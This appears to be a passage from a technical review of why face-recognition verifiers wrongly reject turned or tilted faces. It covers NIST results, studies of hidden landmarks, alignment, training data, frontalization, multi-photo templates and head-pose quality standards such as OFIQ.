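Algorithms from half of the developers in the yaw category reject fewer than one genuine pair in 25, at an FMR a thousand times lower than in the Idiap test. Rotation still multiplies the median FNMR by about five, but the lowest FNMR by less than two. For a typical product, a large yaw is about as much of a problem as replacing the high-quality visa photo with a second webcam picture from the border.

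The kiosk photographs are harder to match, even with a looser threshold. Many of them show people looking down, which fits the finding that pitch does more harm than yaw. But some also cut off part of the face or have other people in the background, so pitch may not be the main reason they are harder.

The yaw category does not show how the FNMR changes between 45° and 90°, because it pools everything from 45° upwards. Most of its pairs may be close to 45°, since people rarely present a full profile when they sit for a visa photo or stop at a border desk.

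Descriptions of the category also differ on which picture shows the turned face. Biometric Update says it is the visa photo. Paravision's *Company delivers #1 global ranking in challenging image category* says the turned faces are in the images compared with high-quality enrolment photos. Neurotechnology says only that the two yaws differ by at least 45°. A turned visa photo would be sharper than a turned webcam picture, and probably easier to match.

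The best algorithms have hardly improved since the category began. Biometric Update's *Paravision takes top spot in accuracy matching to NIST’s new high-angle dataset* (2023) gives the lowest FNMR in June 2023 as 0.0025. The article calls this a percentage, but it is almost certainly a proportion, equal to 0.25%. The lowest FNMR in October 2026 was 0.24%. In 2023, accuracy dropped steeply below the top five algorithms. By March 2025, the sixth-place algorithm had an FNMR of 0.43%, according to Biometric Update's *Japan’s tech giants, Facephi, Innovatrics climb NIST face biometrics ranks*.

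The comparison over time is not fully reliable because the later results may include different photographs. NIST closed its tests in the summer of 2025 to upgrade its computers and bring in new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025).

An algorithm that ranks high on frontal faces can rank lower on turned ones. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that in the spring of 2026, a new algorithm from the American company ROC came fourth on mugshots and fifth on pairs of border photographs, but fourteenth in the yaw category. Fourteenth place may still be only a fraction of a percentage point behind the leaders, though.

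### Full profiles

NIST's recent results for a yaw of 90° come from identification, where software searches a gallery of frontal mugshots for the person in a profile photograph. NIST's older charts of error against yaw, in *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)* and the February 2018 verification report, are out of date because they describe software from before a large change.

By 2020, a few algorithms could match side views to frontal photographs about as well as the best algorithms of 2010 matched frontal photographs to each other. Paravision's *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment* quotes NIST as calling this "a long-sought milestone". Paravision, an American developer, had the best overall result on profiles, but its algorithm still missed 39% of the people who were in the gallery when the threshold was set so that only one in 1,000 searches for an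 absent person returned a false match.

The 39% miss rate was measured at a threshold far stricter than verification needs. If the gallery held 1.6 million people, as in later versions of the test, and the software compared the probe with each of them separately, the FMR per comparison was about 0.001/1,600,000, or six in ten billion. At an FMR of one in a million, the same algorithm would probably have rejected fewer than 39% of genuine pairs. If so, the best software of 2020 already accepted most genuine pairs at every yaw, at least on police photographs with good light and resolution.

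Profile searches have improved since then. ROC (2024) reported in conference slides that several algorithms reached about 95% rank-1 accuracy in a gallery of 1.6 million, but noted that mugshots are a controlled kind of photograph. According to Biometric Update, one developer reported in July 2025 that its new version made two thirds fewer errors on 90° profiles than the previous one.

Rank-1 accuracy is a different measure from FNMR, but it shows that in about 95% of searches, the right person's frontal photograph matched the profile better than those of 1.6 million other people. So a profile still carries enough information to pick out one person among more than a million, even though it shows only one eye and half of the mouth.

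ICAO (2023), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, has published slides from a 2023 talk by NIST's Patrick Grother. They show searches for one person's 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people. A search with a 2014 photograph at 90° yaw returned the portrait at rank 1 with a high score, as did a search with a photograph at 55° pitch. Searches with some other photographs of the same person failed, including one that did not return the portrait among the first 50 candidates. These results show that a photograph can match despite a 90° turn and a ten-year gap, but one person's photographs cannot establish an error rate.

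## Whether hidden landmarks cause the failures

Burgess and colleagues write that the FNMR rises with yaw "most likely" because fewer facial features are visible, but they did not test this. They also suggest that the verifier measures distances between the features it finds, so missing features raise the error rate. However, all five of the verifiers they used compare embeddings instead.

The explanation can do without that mechanism. A turned face might simply give the network less information about the person. In this form, the argument has three premises:

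1. Turning the head hides landmarks.
2. Hiding them is enough to push the distance between genuine pairs past the threshold.
3. Nothing else about the turn adds as much to the distance.

The first premise is true, but only from a certain angle. The far eye and the far mouth corner stay in view until roughly 60°, so their disappearance cannot explain failures at 45°. Skin goes out of view earlier. If one treats the head as an upright cylinder, the part of the frontal picture that a turn removes is (1 − cos(yaw))/2 of the width of the face:

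| Yaw | Share of the frontal width out of view |
|---|---|
| 15° | 2% |
| 30° | 7% |
| 45° | 15% |
| 60° | 25% |
| 75° | 37% |
| 90° | 50% |

The nose hides a little more than this, but the loss is modest at the angles where some verifiers already reject most people.

Hidden landmarks can also cause failures indirectly, when a detector wrongly estimates the position of a hidden eye and the verifier then misaligns the image. Better landmarks could fix the misalignment, but nothing can restore skin that the camera did not record, so the two effects need separate evidence.

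The angle itself lowers the scores. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025) compared a frontal picture with pictures that other cameras took of the same person at the same moment, so expression and hairstyle could not differ. Scores still fell as the angle grew, and much faster for cameras above or below the face than for cameras to the side. But changing the camera angle hides parts of the face, moves the rest and disturbs the alignment all at once, so this comparison cannot separate the causes.

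### When both heads are turned

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification*, found that two side views of the same person often do not match well, which suggests that failures do not come only from comparing a front view with a side view. They tested five networks on more than 20 million pairs from IJB-B, a benchmark of varied photographs and video frames. Accuracy fell as the difference in yaw between the paired images grew, and it fell much faster beyond 30°.

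Lu and colleagues then took the pairs that differed by 15° or less in yaw and sorted them by average yaw. Pairs with an average above 45° were matched about as poorly as pairs that differed by more than 45°. The researchers conclude that such faces are hard to match whatever the difference in yaw, "because a large part of facial information is missing".

This is the best evidence for the occlusion explanation, but some pairs in the "similar yaw" group may have shown very different views of the face. Lu and colleagues averaged the embedding of each picture with that of its mirror image and used yaws from 0° to 90°, ignoring direction. A face turned 60° to the left and one turned 60° to the right would therefore count as having the same yaw, although the pictures show opposite halves of the face.

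Results on the Celebrities in Frontal-Profile (CFP) dataset also suggest that missing information by itself does limited damage to accuracy. The best network that Lu and colleagues tested on it classified 99.7% of frontal pairs and 98.1% of frontal–profile pairs correctly. In the study that introduced the dataset, people scored 96.2% and 94.6%. Both the network and the people lost only 1.6 percentage points when one picture showed half a face.

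Lu and colleagues attribute the contrast to the other difficulties in IJB-B, which make a turned head more harmful. A sharp profile may contain enough detail to identify someone, but a blurred, badly lit one does not. If they are right, hidden parts of the face matter most when the visible parts are poorly captured, as they often are in surveillance footage.

### Sunglasses, scarves and masks

Sunglasses and scarves test the second premise more directly than turned heads do, because they hide some features without moving the others. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues used frontal photographs from the AR face dataset and the same kind of strict threshold as in their rotation test (an FMR of 0.1%). ArcFace-100, Zoo-AttentionNet and Idiap-ResNet50 rejected only about 1% of genuine pairs with covered faces. This surprised the researchers, because nobody had trained these networks specifically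 for covered faces.

The number of hidden landmarks alone does not determine the error rate. Sunglasses cover two of the five landmarks that verifiers usually align by, a scarf over the mouth covers at least two, and a full profile hides two (the far eye and the far mouth corner). Zoo-AttentionNet rejected about 1% of the covered faces but nearly every full profile.

The comparison has limits. The test group contained only 43 people, so even zero rejections would be compatible with a true rejection rate of up to 7%. A profile view also hides more of the face than sunglasses do. And because the researchers marked the eye positions by hand, the sunglasses could not disrupt the alignment, as they might in a verifier that locates the eyes automatically. The test does show that a network can produce an embedding close enough to the reference to match when both eyes, or the mouth, are covered.

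FaceNet did much worse and rejected 29% of genuine pairs with sunglasses. For this network, hiding the eyes may be enough to cause many failures. But it also rejected about 35% of faces at a yaw of 45°, where both eyes are visible, and 49% of screaming faces. A scream distorts the face but hides little of it, except perhaps the eyes if people squeeze them shut. FaceNet seems to fail often when a face's appearance changes a lot, whether or not the change hides part of the face.

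A forensic test gives more support to the occlusion explanation. Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023), in *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, imitated a police line-up with computer-generated faces. The software had to match a probe to one of six frontal pictures, one of the right person and five of the other people who looked most similar. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time.

| Probe | ArcFace | FaceNet |
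|---|---|---|
| Head turned or tilted by more than 30° | 93.8% | 70.5% |
| Dark glasses, a mask or both | 91.4% | 68.2% |

ArcFace chose correctly in 95.6% of line-ups when the face was neither covered nor turned. Glasses and masks lowered its accuracy by about four percentage points, and rotation lowered it by about two. Covering the face also lowered FaceNet's accuracy slightly more than turning the head did.

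These numbers are weaker evidence about verification than they seem. A line-up has no threshold, so it can count a match as correct that a verifier would reject. The rotation group also mixes yaw, pitch and roll, and Norman and colleagues do not say how far beyond 30° the heads went. Many of those faces probably still showed both eyes. The occlusion group includes people wearing both dark glasses and a mask, which leave little of the face visible except the forehead and the edges.

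Covered faces are harder to verify in ordinary photographs than the AR results suggest. Lu and colleagues sorted the IJB-B pairs by whether the nose and mouth were visible, and separately by whether the forehead was. Accuracy fell sharply when one of the two pictures hid the part, and hiding it in both made little further difference. The forehead contains none of the five alignment landmarks, so the drop there must come from something other than a missing landmark, such as the loss of visible skin and hairline, or the hat or hair covering them.

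The second premise therefore holds for some networks and photographs, but not for good networks and clear pictures, at least for the amount of face that sunglasses or a scarf would cover.

### The same view, with different results

Burgess and colleagues tested five verifiers on the same people at a yaw of 60°, seen from the same side, with the same parts of the face hidden. Face-api.js rejected about 8% of genuine pairs and ArcFace rejected 85%. A looser threshold for face-api.js does not explain the difference.

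Hidden landmarks could still cause ArcFace's rejections even if face-api.js copes with them, because one verifier may be more vulnerable than another. But then a full explanation also has to identify what makes a particular verifier vulnerable, which is the part an engineer could change.

The reply does not work at 45°, where the same copy of ArcFace already rejected about 56% of genuine pairs. Both eyes, the nose tip and both mouth corners were still visible. The far nostril, the inner corner of the far eye and some of the cheek may have been hidden, but it is hard to believe that such a small loss would cause a network that otherwise recognises faces to fail.

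In *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) show how little of a face a network needs. They trained separate networks on small windows of the usual 112-pixel crop. One window, 56 pixels square, covered the centre and left out the mouth. The network given only this quarter of the crop correctly classified 98.8% of the frontal–profile pairs in CFP, compared with 99.3% for a network given the whole crop. A network given a window of the same size that began just below the eyes also reached 98.8%.

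In the profile pictures, each window contained even less than a quarter of a face, because half the face was out of view. These networks were trained on small windows, so a network trained on whole faces might not tolerate the same loss. The accuracy was also measured at a threshold suited to these pairs, and a much stricter one would reject more of them. Still, the visible part of the face evidently contains enough information to match most profiles.

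### Comparing different views

The front and the side of a face look different even where both pictures show the same parts. To see the effect of this, Ozturk and colleagues cut each crop into 28-pixel windows and first compared each window only with the one at the same position in the other picture. This gave 97.0% accuracy on the frontal–profile pairs. They then built a network that in effect compares each of 33 windows with all 33 in the other picture (1,089 comparisons), and accuracy rose to 99.3%.

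The error rate fell by about three quarters, although the photographs hid as much of the face as before. On LFW, where most faces are closer to frontal, the same change raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. The researchers also trained the two systems differently, so the position of the windows may not account for the whole gain. But the windows do move, since only 20% of them had their best match at the same position in the genuine frontal–profile pairs, compared with 46% on LFW.

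Cao and colleagues sorted errors by yaw, and their results suggest the same conclusion. With one threshold for all pairs, most false non-matches came from frontal–profile pairs, and most false matches came from pairs of turned faces.

This is compatible with the finding by Lu and colleagues that pairs of turned faces do badly. They compared their groups at equal FMRs, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. For example, the threshold for an FMR of 0.1% might be a distance of 0.60 for frontal pairs but 0.40 for profile pairs, because profiles of strangers resemble one another. A genuine pair of profiles at 0.50 would then fail at its own group's threshold but pass at the ordinary threshold of 0.60.

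Missing information thus makes people in profile harder to tell apart, which mostly leads to false matches when a single threshold is used. When a turned head causes a false non-match at a border gate or in an exam, the system is comparing a turned face with a frontal one. The difference in view explains this pattern better than hidden landmarks do, because two profiles hide more landmarks than a profile and a frontal face.

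In *Minimizing Number of Distinct Poses for Pose-Invariant Face Recognition*, Ung, Mantini and Shah (2025) report results that suggest a cause other than hidden landmarks, although they blame hidden landmarks in their introduction. They used M2FPA, a dataset of 229 people photographed at many combinations of yaw and pitch. For each range of yaw, they took an ArcFace network already trained on a large set of mostly frontal faces and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on pictures from that range only. The network then had to identify 67 new people, with one probe each from the same range and a gallery of 15 pictures per person. The table gives rank-1 accuracy for three of the networks.

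| Fine-tuning pictures and probes | Gallery at −90° to −70° | Gallery at −15° to 15° | Gallery at 70° to 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90° to −70° | 96% | 12% | 24% |
| −15° to 15° | 85% | 100% | 91% |
| 70° to 90° | 39% | 22% | 99% |

Profile probes matched profiles from the same side almost perfectly, even though one eye and half of the face were missing from both pictures. They succeeded only 12% to 22% of the time against frontal galleries. A frontal picture shows everything that a profile shows and more, so a shortage of visible landmarks in the gallery cannot explain the failures. Profiles from the opposite side did better than frontal pictures, although they share almost nothing with the probe except the outline.

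The 12% and 22% still overstate how much view affects an ordinary verifier. The network fine-tuned on nearly frontal faces matched its frontal probes to profile galleries 85% to 91% of the time. The similarity between two pictures does not depend on which is the probe, so swapping the roles can hardly explain the gap between these results. Most of the gap probably comes from the fine-tuning, which trained two of the networks on profiles but not on how profiles relate to frontal faces. The same-side results may be inflated, because the pictures come from a single studio dataset and some must be very similar.

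A comparison of pitch avoids part of this problem. Ung and colleagues identified 79% of probes pitched 30° in the direction they call positive when the gallery faces were pitched the same way or level, but only 58% when the gallery faces were pitched the other way or level. The same parts of the face were out of view in the probes in both cases, and the difference in view alone lowered the identification rate by 21 percentage points. For probes pitched in the negative direction, it lowered the rate by 7 points.

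If a difference in view causes failures, a gallery with several views should prevent many of them. When every person's gallery contained pictures from all angles, Ung and colleagues identified between 94% and 100% of probes in each range of yaw. With views at −45°, 0° and 45° only, they identified about 90% of probes from the full range, up to complete profiles. With one picture for each of the three views, and probes with more varied pitch, they identified 82%, and using nine views did not improve the result. They did not test a frontal-only gallery on the same probes, so the size of the gain is unknown. A gallery of 67 people is also far too small to determine how these networks would perform at a strict threshold.

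### Bad alignment

Tilting the head towards a shoulder, called roll, hides no part of the face, so it can be used to study alignment separately from hidden landmarks. In principle, alignment removes roll completely, but Lu and colleagues found lower accuracy in IJB-B when two faces differed in roll by more than 30°. They suspect that their software misplaced the landmarks on strongly tilted faces and therefore failed to straighten the pictures. People who tilt their heads that far may also be moving or lying down, which could make the photographs worse in other ways.

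For yaw, the clearest possible case is Zoo-AttentionNet, whose performance collapsed beyond 45°. At those angles, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues switched to other alignment points and had to guess their positions. The same network handled sunglasses and scarves, so a general difficulty with hidden features is unlikely to be the cause. Poor alignment of the profile images is more plausible, though the network may also have been trained on too few profiles.

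Hidden landmarks did play a part in the collapse. Once the far eye had gone out of view, the researchers had to switch to a different alignment and crop.

Networks that tolerate poor alignment should have a clear advantage on turned faces if alignment is a main cause of the failures. The available comparisons show only a small one:

- KP-RPE, which uses landmark positions to make up for bad alignment, scored 95.4% on the pose benchmark CPLFW. ArcFace scored 94.5% in the same comparison by Ozturk and colleagues. On the frontal–profile pairs of CFP, KP-RPE was 0.1 points behind.
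- SapiensID, which Kim and colleagues designed to recognise people without first aligning their faces, averaged 97.3% on five face benchmarks. A conventional network trained on aligned crops of the same images averaged 97.6%.

Neither result rules out bad alignment as a cause of the failures. The pictures in these benchmarks were already aligned, so they barely tested whether a network can cope with bad alignment. The networks also differ in design. Giving the same network good and bad crops of the same turned faces would be a much better test.

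Beyond a certain angle, the software may find no face to align. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* found that false rejections rose sharply when cameras were far above or below the face, particularly because the software more often failed to acquire a face.

### Too few profiles in training

Cao and colleagues blame the failures on the small number of profiles in training sets. The simplest test is to add profiles and change nothing else, and Mesec and Jović came close to this. They trained one network on ordinary pictures and another with the help of a program that turns frontal faces into 90° profiles, then compared them on six sets of test pairs. The second network was slightly worse on LFW and better on the other five. It gained most on CPLFW and on the frontal–profile pairs of CFP, whose yaws differ by 69° on average.

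The test pictures hid as much of the face for the second network as for the first, so missing information alone cannot have caused the errors that the second network avoided. Real profiles might have helped more than generated ones, because the program has to invent whatever the frontal picture does not show.

Ung and colleagues showed how strongly training can affect matching between frontal and profile pictures. They fine-tuned networks from the same starting weights and tested them on the same 67 people. Frontal–profile searches succeeded 12% or 91% of the time, depending on which pictures the researchers used for fine-tuning. This is an extreme case, and the networks that failed had been fine-tuned only on profiles, whereas training sets usually have too few of them.

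A shortage of profiles cannot be the whole explanation either. Lu and colleagues trained three of their networks on the same 3.7 million pictures and tested them on CFP:

| Network | Errors on frontal pairs | Errors on frontal–profile pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-2_S, 101 layers, input of 224 pixels | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| CNN-1, 27 layers, input of 128 pixels | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| CNN-4, trained for several tasks at once | 1.8% | 8.8% |

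All three networks were trained on the same profiles, yet the worst made more than four times as many errors on frontal–profile pairs as the best. A larger network with sharper input apparently learns more from the same few profiles. The networks rank in the same order on frontal pairs, so part of the difference is in general accuracy rather than in how well they handle turned faces.

Cao and colleagues also showed that some errors come from the embedding itself. They attached a small correction program to trained networks that shifted the embedding of a turned face by an amount that depended on its yaw. This cut frontal–profile errors by about 8% without changing the original network. The program could not recover anything the camera had missed, so at least the errors it removed came from where the network had placed the face.

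### Which explanation fits which angles

Up to 30° of head rotation, there are few failures for hidden landmarks to explain. Every verifier that Burgess and colleagues tested still accepted most genuine pairs at 30°. All five alignment landmarks are visible at that angle, and the cylinder model puts only 7% of the frontal width out of view.

Two of the verifiers that Burgess and colleagues tested, ArcFace and FaceNet, began to reject most people between 30° and 50° of rotation. The far eye was still visible at those angles, and ArcFace-100 rejected nobody at 45°. These early failures therefore probably come from the particular verifier's weights or alignment, and hidden landmarks are the least likely explanation.

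The causes are hardest to separate from 50° to about 70°, because the far eye and mouth corner go out of view, detectors start to guess their positions, and researchers switch to other alignment points, all within a few degrees. OpenFace's FNMR rose above 50% at about 56°. Hidden landmarks may well contribute here, but the evidence from Zoo-AttentionNet suggests that they do so largely by making the alignment less accurate. The low FNMR of face-api.js at 60° means that a verifier can still work well in much of this range.

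Beyond 70°, missing information is a more plausible cause of the failures. Face-api.js's FNMR rose from 37% at 75° to 80% at 90°, as the hidden share of the face approached half. The loss of the far eye cannot explain that rise, because the eye was mostly hidden before the rise began. Other causes could also contribute, since profiles differ most from frontal views and are the rarest views in training pictures. The searches with profile mugshots suggest that half a face is usually enough for a good network if the picture is clear. It may not be enough in a blurred picture from a surveillance camera.

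A direct test, which none of the studies above included, would start from three-dimensional scans of real people. Researchers would render each face from the front and at 60°, then make a third picture by painting over the parts of the frontal view that the 60° turn hides. The distance between the original and painted frontal pictures would measure the effect of the missing parts, and the additional distance to the turned face would measure everything else. The paint would be unlike the network's training images and could add some distance of its own, so the test would tend to overstate the effect of hidden landmarks.

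## Measures that reduce false non-matches on turned faces

Operators can use software to correct a photograph of a turned face, use a network trained on more profile images, store more reference images, or ask the person to face the camera. These measures address different causes, so whether each one works is also evidence about why turned faces produce false non-matches.

### Generating a frontal view

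Frontalization software takes a picture of a turned face and computes how that face would look from the front, and the verifier uses the computed picture in the comparison. The new picture has two eyes and two mouth corners in the usual places, so this should help a lot if missing landmarks caused most false non-matches. However, the camera did not record the far side of the face. The software has to fill it in from the near side and from patterns in other people's faces, and the result may not resemble the person.

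In *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025), Norman and Farid tested two programs that correct head pose. NextFace fits a three-dimensional model to the face and renders it from the front. CFR-GAN works on the flat picture, turning the face and filling in covered parts in one step. CFR-GAN blurred the skin, and NextFace sometimes warped the face or left out the neck, so the researchers also ran the output through CodeFormer, which restores damaged pictures of faces.

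They used 491,414 photographs of 10,575 people, mostly celebrities, and arranged them in line-ups of six. For each source picture, ArcFace or FaceNet had to pick out another picture of the same person from among five lookalikes. The table shows how often each network chose correctly:

| Treatment of the line-up pictures | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 73.0% |
| CFR-GAN | 80.4% | 58.7% |
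| CFR-GAN, then CodeFormer | 77.8% | 68.7% |
| NextFace | 43.4% | 25.0% |
| NextFace, then CodeFormer | 56.6% | 46.4% |

Every treatment lowered accuracy. With NextFace, FaceNet did little better than guessing, which would succeed 17% of the time.

Norman and Farid's test design put frontalization at a disadvantage. They frontalized every picture in the line-up, including those that were already frontal and could not benefit. They left the source picture unprocessed, so the networks always compared a frontalized picture with an unprocessed one. They also did not report results by yaw, so the programs might help at 60° and still do harm overall.

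A second experiment treated only the line-ups that the networks had got wrong. CFR-GAN with CodeFormer corrected 31.9% of ArcFace's failures and 42.1% of FaceNet's, which would raise their accuracy to 92.8% and 84.4%. Picking a face at random would correct about 17% of the failures. Treating only the failures cannot lower accuracy, because the correct decisions stay unchanged, but it is not possible in real use, where nobody knows in advance which decisions are wrong.

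Norman and Farid therefore trained a classifier to predict failures from features such as sharpness, lighting and head angle. They present ArcFace's 92.8% as the result with this classifier, but it matches the accuracy expected if every failure were known in advance (89.5 + 0.319 × 10.5 ≈ 92.8). Their counts for the classifier imply a much smaller gain. On 48,965 test pictures, the classifier flagged 3,470 line-ups. The treatment corrected 221 of these and made 31 correct results wrong, a net gain of 190, or 0.4 percentage points.

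Mesec and Jović found similar harm with another frontalization program, FFWM. When they ran the frontal–profile pairs of CFP through it before comparing them, the accuracy of an ordinary network fell from 97.9% to 85.2%, which means it made about seven times as many errors.

FFWM did much better on Multi-PIE, however. In a test with 137 people, among the published results that Mesec and Jović collected, a network called Light CNN identified 5.5% of full profiles without FFWM and 93.2% with it. FFWM's developers had trained it on other people photographed in the same studio. Mesec and Jović suspect that it had adapted too closely to that small dataset, which would explain why it did so badly on CFP.

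The Multi-PIE result is evidence against missing information as the main cause, at least for Light CNN. A frontalization program receives only the profile, so it cannot add anything true about the hidden side of this particular face. If 93% of the profiles were identifiable afterwards, the visible half must have contained enough to tell these people apart. (Telling 137 people apart is much easier than verifying one person at a strict threshold.)

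The programs in the other tests also put landmarks, including invented ones, in their usual places, yet accuracy fell. A frontal layout evidently helps the network only if the software also preserves what is distinctive about the visible half of the face.

### Training on generated profiles

Defrontalization, the reverse of frontalization, is used only while the network is being trained. Mesec and Jović modified FFWM to turn half of a frontal face into a 90° profile. This is arguably easier than frontalization, since a frontal picture shows more of the face than a profile does. Each frontal picture can also yield two profiles, one for each side.

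They trained the modified program on frontal and profile pictures of about 50,000 people. They then applied it to roughly 20% of the pictures in a training set of 5.8 million, choosing from those closest to frontal. They used ArcFace's method to train one network on the altered set and another on the original.

The table compares the two networks against FFWM's frontalization. The first three columns give rank-1 accuracy on Multi-PIE, and the last gives verification accuracy on CFP. FFWM's Multi-PIE results use Light CNN, and its CFP result uses the network in the first row.

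| Method | 60° | 75° | 90° | CFP, frontal–profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.6% | 70.0% | 97.9% |
| Training with generated profiles | 99.8% | 97.0% | 78.6% | 98.1% |
| Frontalization with FFWM | 98.9% | 97.2% | 93.2% | 85.2% |

Both networks that Mesec and Jović trained identified every probe at rotations up to 45°. At 90°, training on generated profiles reduced the error rate from 30% to 21%. Accuracy also rose at 75°, even though the generated images were all full profiles, so the network seems to have learned something about turned faces in general. The difference at 60° was less than one person in 137 and could be chance.

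The gain on everyday photographs was small, about 15 of the 7,000 frontal–profile pairs in CFP. Mesec and Jović trained only one network of each kind, and two training runs on the same pictures can differ by a few pairs.

Still, the method doesn't slow the verifier after training. With the new network, it takes 5 milliseconds per picture, as before, while adding FFWM raises this to 11. The method also never replaces the face in a probe with a partly invented one. Any mistakes in the generated profiles affect the training set, which also contains millions of real pictures.

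The improvement at 90° suggests that a shortage of profiles causes some of the failures. It does not show how many, because the program that generated the profiles often changed the lighting, though it preserved eyebrows and noses well. Even with about a million generated profiles, more than a fifth of the probes went unidentified, whereas FFWM with Light CNN failed on only 7% at the same angle. Most of the remaining errors therefore probably don't come from missing information either.

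### Enrolling several photographs

A verifier can also average the embeddings of several reference images into a single template, as in the test by de Freitas Pereira and colleagues. Averaging partly cancels out differences in lighting, expression and sharpness.

In *SqueezeFacePoseNet* (2020), Alonso-Fernandez, Barrachina and colleagues tested three networks, first comparing single pictures and then templates made from five pictures with the same pose. One network, also called SqueezeFacePoseNet, takes up only 4.4 megabytes and is meant for phones. The other two, ResNet50ft and SENet50ft, are more than 30 times larger. The test set had ten frontal, ten three-quarter and ten profile pictures of each of 368 celebrities.

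They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where FNMR and FMR are the same:

| Network | Frontal–frontal, 1 picture | Frontal–frontal, 5 pictures | Frontal–profile, 1 picture | Frontal–profile, 5 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeFacePoseNet | 6.39% | 0.27% | 8.15% | 1.23% |
| ResNet50ft | 4.14% | 0.01% | 4.99% | 0.14% |
| SENet50ft | 3.86% | 0.02% | 4.48% | 0.14% |

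Using five pictures cut the frontal–profile error rate by a factor of nearly 7 for the small network and more than 30 for the large ones. The exact factors for the large networks are uncertain because an error rate of 0.14% is only two of the 1,472 genuine pairs.

Averaging reduced the frontal–frontal errors by a larger factor, so it does not specifically correct for rotation. With single pictures, replacing a frontal face with a profile raised SqueezeFacePoseNet's error rate by only 1.8 percentage points, from 6.4%, so most of the errors that averaging removed would have occurred even if the head had not been turned.

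A short calculation shows why averaging has a limit. Let c be the cosine similarity between two pictures of a person in the same pose, and q the similarity between a frontal picture and a profile of that person. If both templates average k pictures, the similarity between them is

q / [(1 + (k − 1)c) / k]

With invented values of c = 0.60 and q = 0.40, the similarity rises from 0.40 for single pictures to 0.59 for five on each side of the comparison. With an unlimited number of pictures, it approaches q/c, or 0.67, whereas the similarity between two templates with the same pose would approach 1. The difference comes from the pose, so adding frontal photographs cannot remove it.

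The experiment was also more favourable than most real uses, because both sides of each comparison had five pictures. A passport gate has one reference portrait, and a random check during an exam may produce only one probe. In the example above, averaging five reference images but using a single probe gives a similarity of 0.49 instead of 0.59. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues add that their pictures came from different occasions, and that five shots taken in quick succession would probably help less. Even with five pictures on each side, SqueezeFacePoseNet still rejected up to 10% of genuine pairs with different poses at an FMR of 0.1%, while the two large networks rejected fewer than 0.5%.

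If the difference in view causes many of the failures, storing side views should prevent more of them than storing extra frontal views. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues proposed mixing poses in one template but did not test it. Ung and colleagues later identified about 90% of probes using galleries at −45°, 0° and 45°, which is consistent with this idea but does not prove it. An exam program could collect side views by asking candidates to turn their heads when they register, but this isn't possible with a passport portrait.

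If the verifier stores several views separately and accepts a match with any one of them, an impostor gets several chances. With three independent references and an FMR of 0.1% for each, the combined FMR is 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.3%, so the operator has to tighten the threshold to compensate. Averaging the views avoids the extra chances, but the average of a frontal picture and a profile may not be close to either.

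### Refusing or retaking the photograph

*A Quantitative Method for Shoulder Presentation Evaluation in Biometric Identity Documents* (Ridao, 2025) reports that international standards limit head rotation in passport portraits to about 5° in yaw and pitch and 8° in roll. The yaw limit is far below the angles at which verifiers begin to fail. The limits are strict partly because a portrait may stay in use for ten years and has to suit human examiners as well as software, as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2025) explains. Errors in the two pictures can also add up. If the face is turned 10° to the left in the reference and 20° to the right in the probe, the views differ by 30°.

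Such a narrow limit is hard to check. With the face measurements assumed earlier, a yaw of 5° reduces the apparent distance between the eyes by 0.4% and moves the nose tip by less than 3 mm. Gentric (2021), of the biometrics company IDEMIA, notes that people estimate yaw and pitch very imprecisely from one image, whereas roll is easy to compute from the positions of the eyes. ICAO (2007) reported that the quality-checking software of the time could not confirm any of the three angles to within 5°.

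The current standard for automatic checks is ISO/IEC 29794-5, and its reference implementation is a free program called OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality). OFIQ first detects the face. Then, according to Merkle's *Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ)* (2025), a neural network called 3DDFA_V2 estimates the head's yaw, pitch and roll. The program converts each angle into a whole-number score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for faces closer to frontal. Another network computes an overall quality score for the picture.

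Separate pose scores, unlike the overall score, show what is wrong with a picture, so a kiosk can tell a traveller to turn their head or lower their chin. Busch (2026) stresses the need for this feedback in *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ*, and Grimmer and colleagues designed their own pose score, based on a draft of the standard, to provide it.

ISO/IEC 29794-5 requires quality software to score head pose in identity document portraits and enrolment pictures. Scoring is optional for probes that a verifier uses once and immediately. The standard sets no pass mark, but a separate technical report will recommend thresholds, according to *OFIQ*, a list of answers from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border databases. If the operator has not set a limit, software can therefore accept a portrait turned by 10° and still comply with the standard.

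OFIQ's pose estimates had mixed results in NIST's tests of 36 algorithms, ranking between 4th and 19th for yaw and between 4th and 34th for pitch, depending on the set of pictures. Merkle says errors in face detection heavily distorted these results. The rankings don't show the size of the errors in degrees, but a weak pitch estimate would be a problem because several studies found that pitch does more harm than yaw.

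Probes do not need to meet the head-pose limits for portraits. Kurz, Carnap and Henniger (2026), in *Impact of Head Pose Angles on Face Image Quality and Recognition Performance*, point out that capturing a precisely frontal pose can take several attempts, so looser limits would speed up border checks. They used OFIQ's head angles to validate thresholds for how far a probe may deviate from frontal without impairing recognition.

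The limits on head rotation should probably depend on its direction, since Urbanová and colleagues found that an upward tilt caused trouble at a smaller angle than a turn to the side. A gate could reasonably accept a yaw of 15°, which is within the range where the verifiers tested by Grimmer and colleagues were stable, and set a stricter limit for upward tilt. Its operators would still have to check both limits with their own verifier, because verifiers differ so much.

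Testers measure the benefit of refusing poor pictures by discarding those with the lowest quality scores and recalculating the FNMR. In NIST's tests, OFIQ's overall score ranked first among 52 algorithms on this measure when 5% of the pictures were discarded. The calculation does not account for what happens to the people whose pictures the software refuses.

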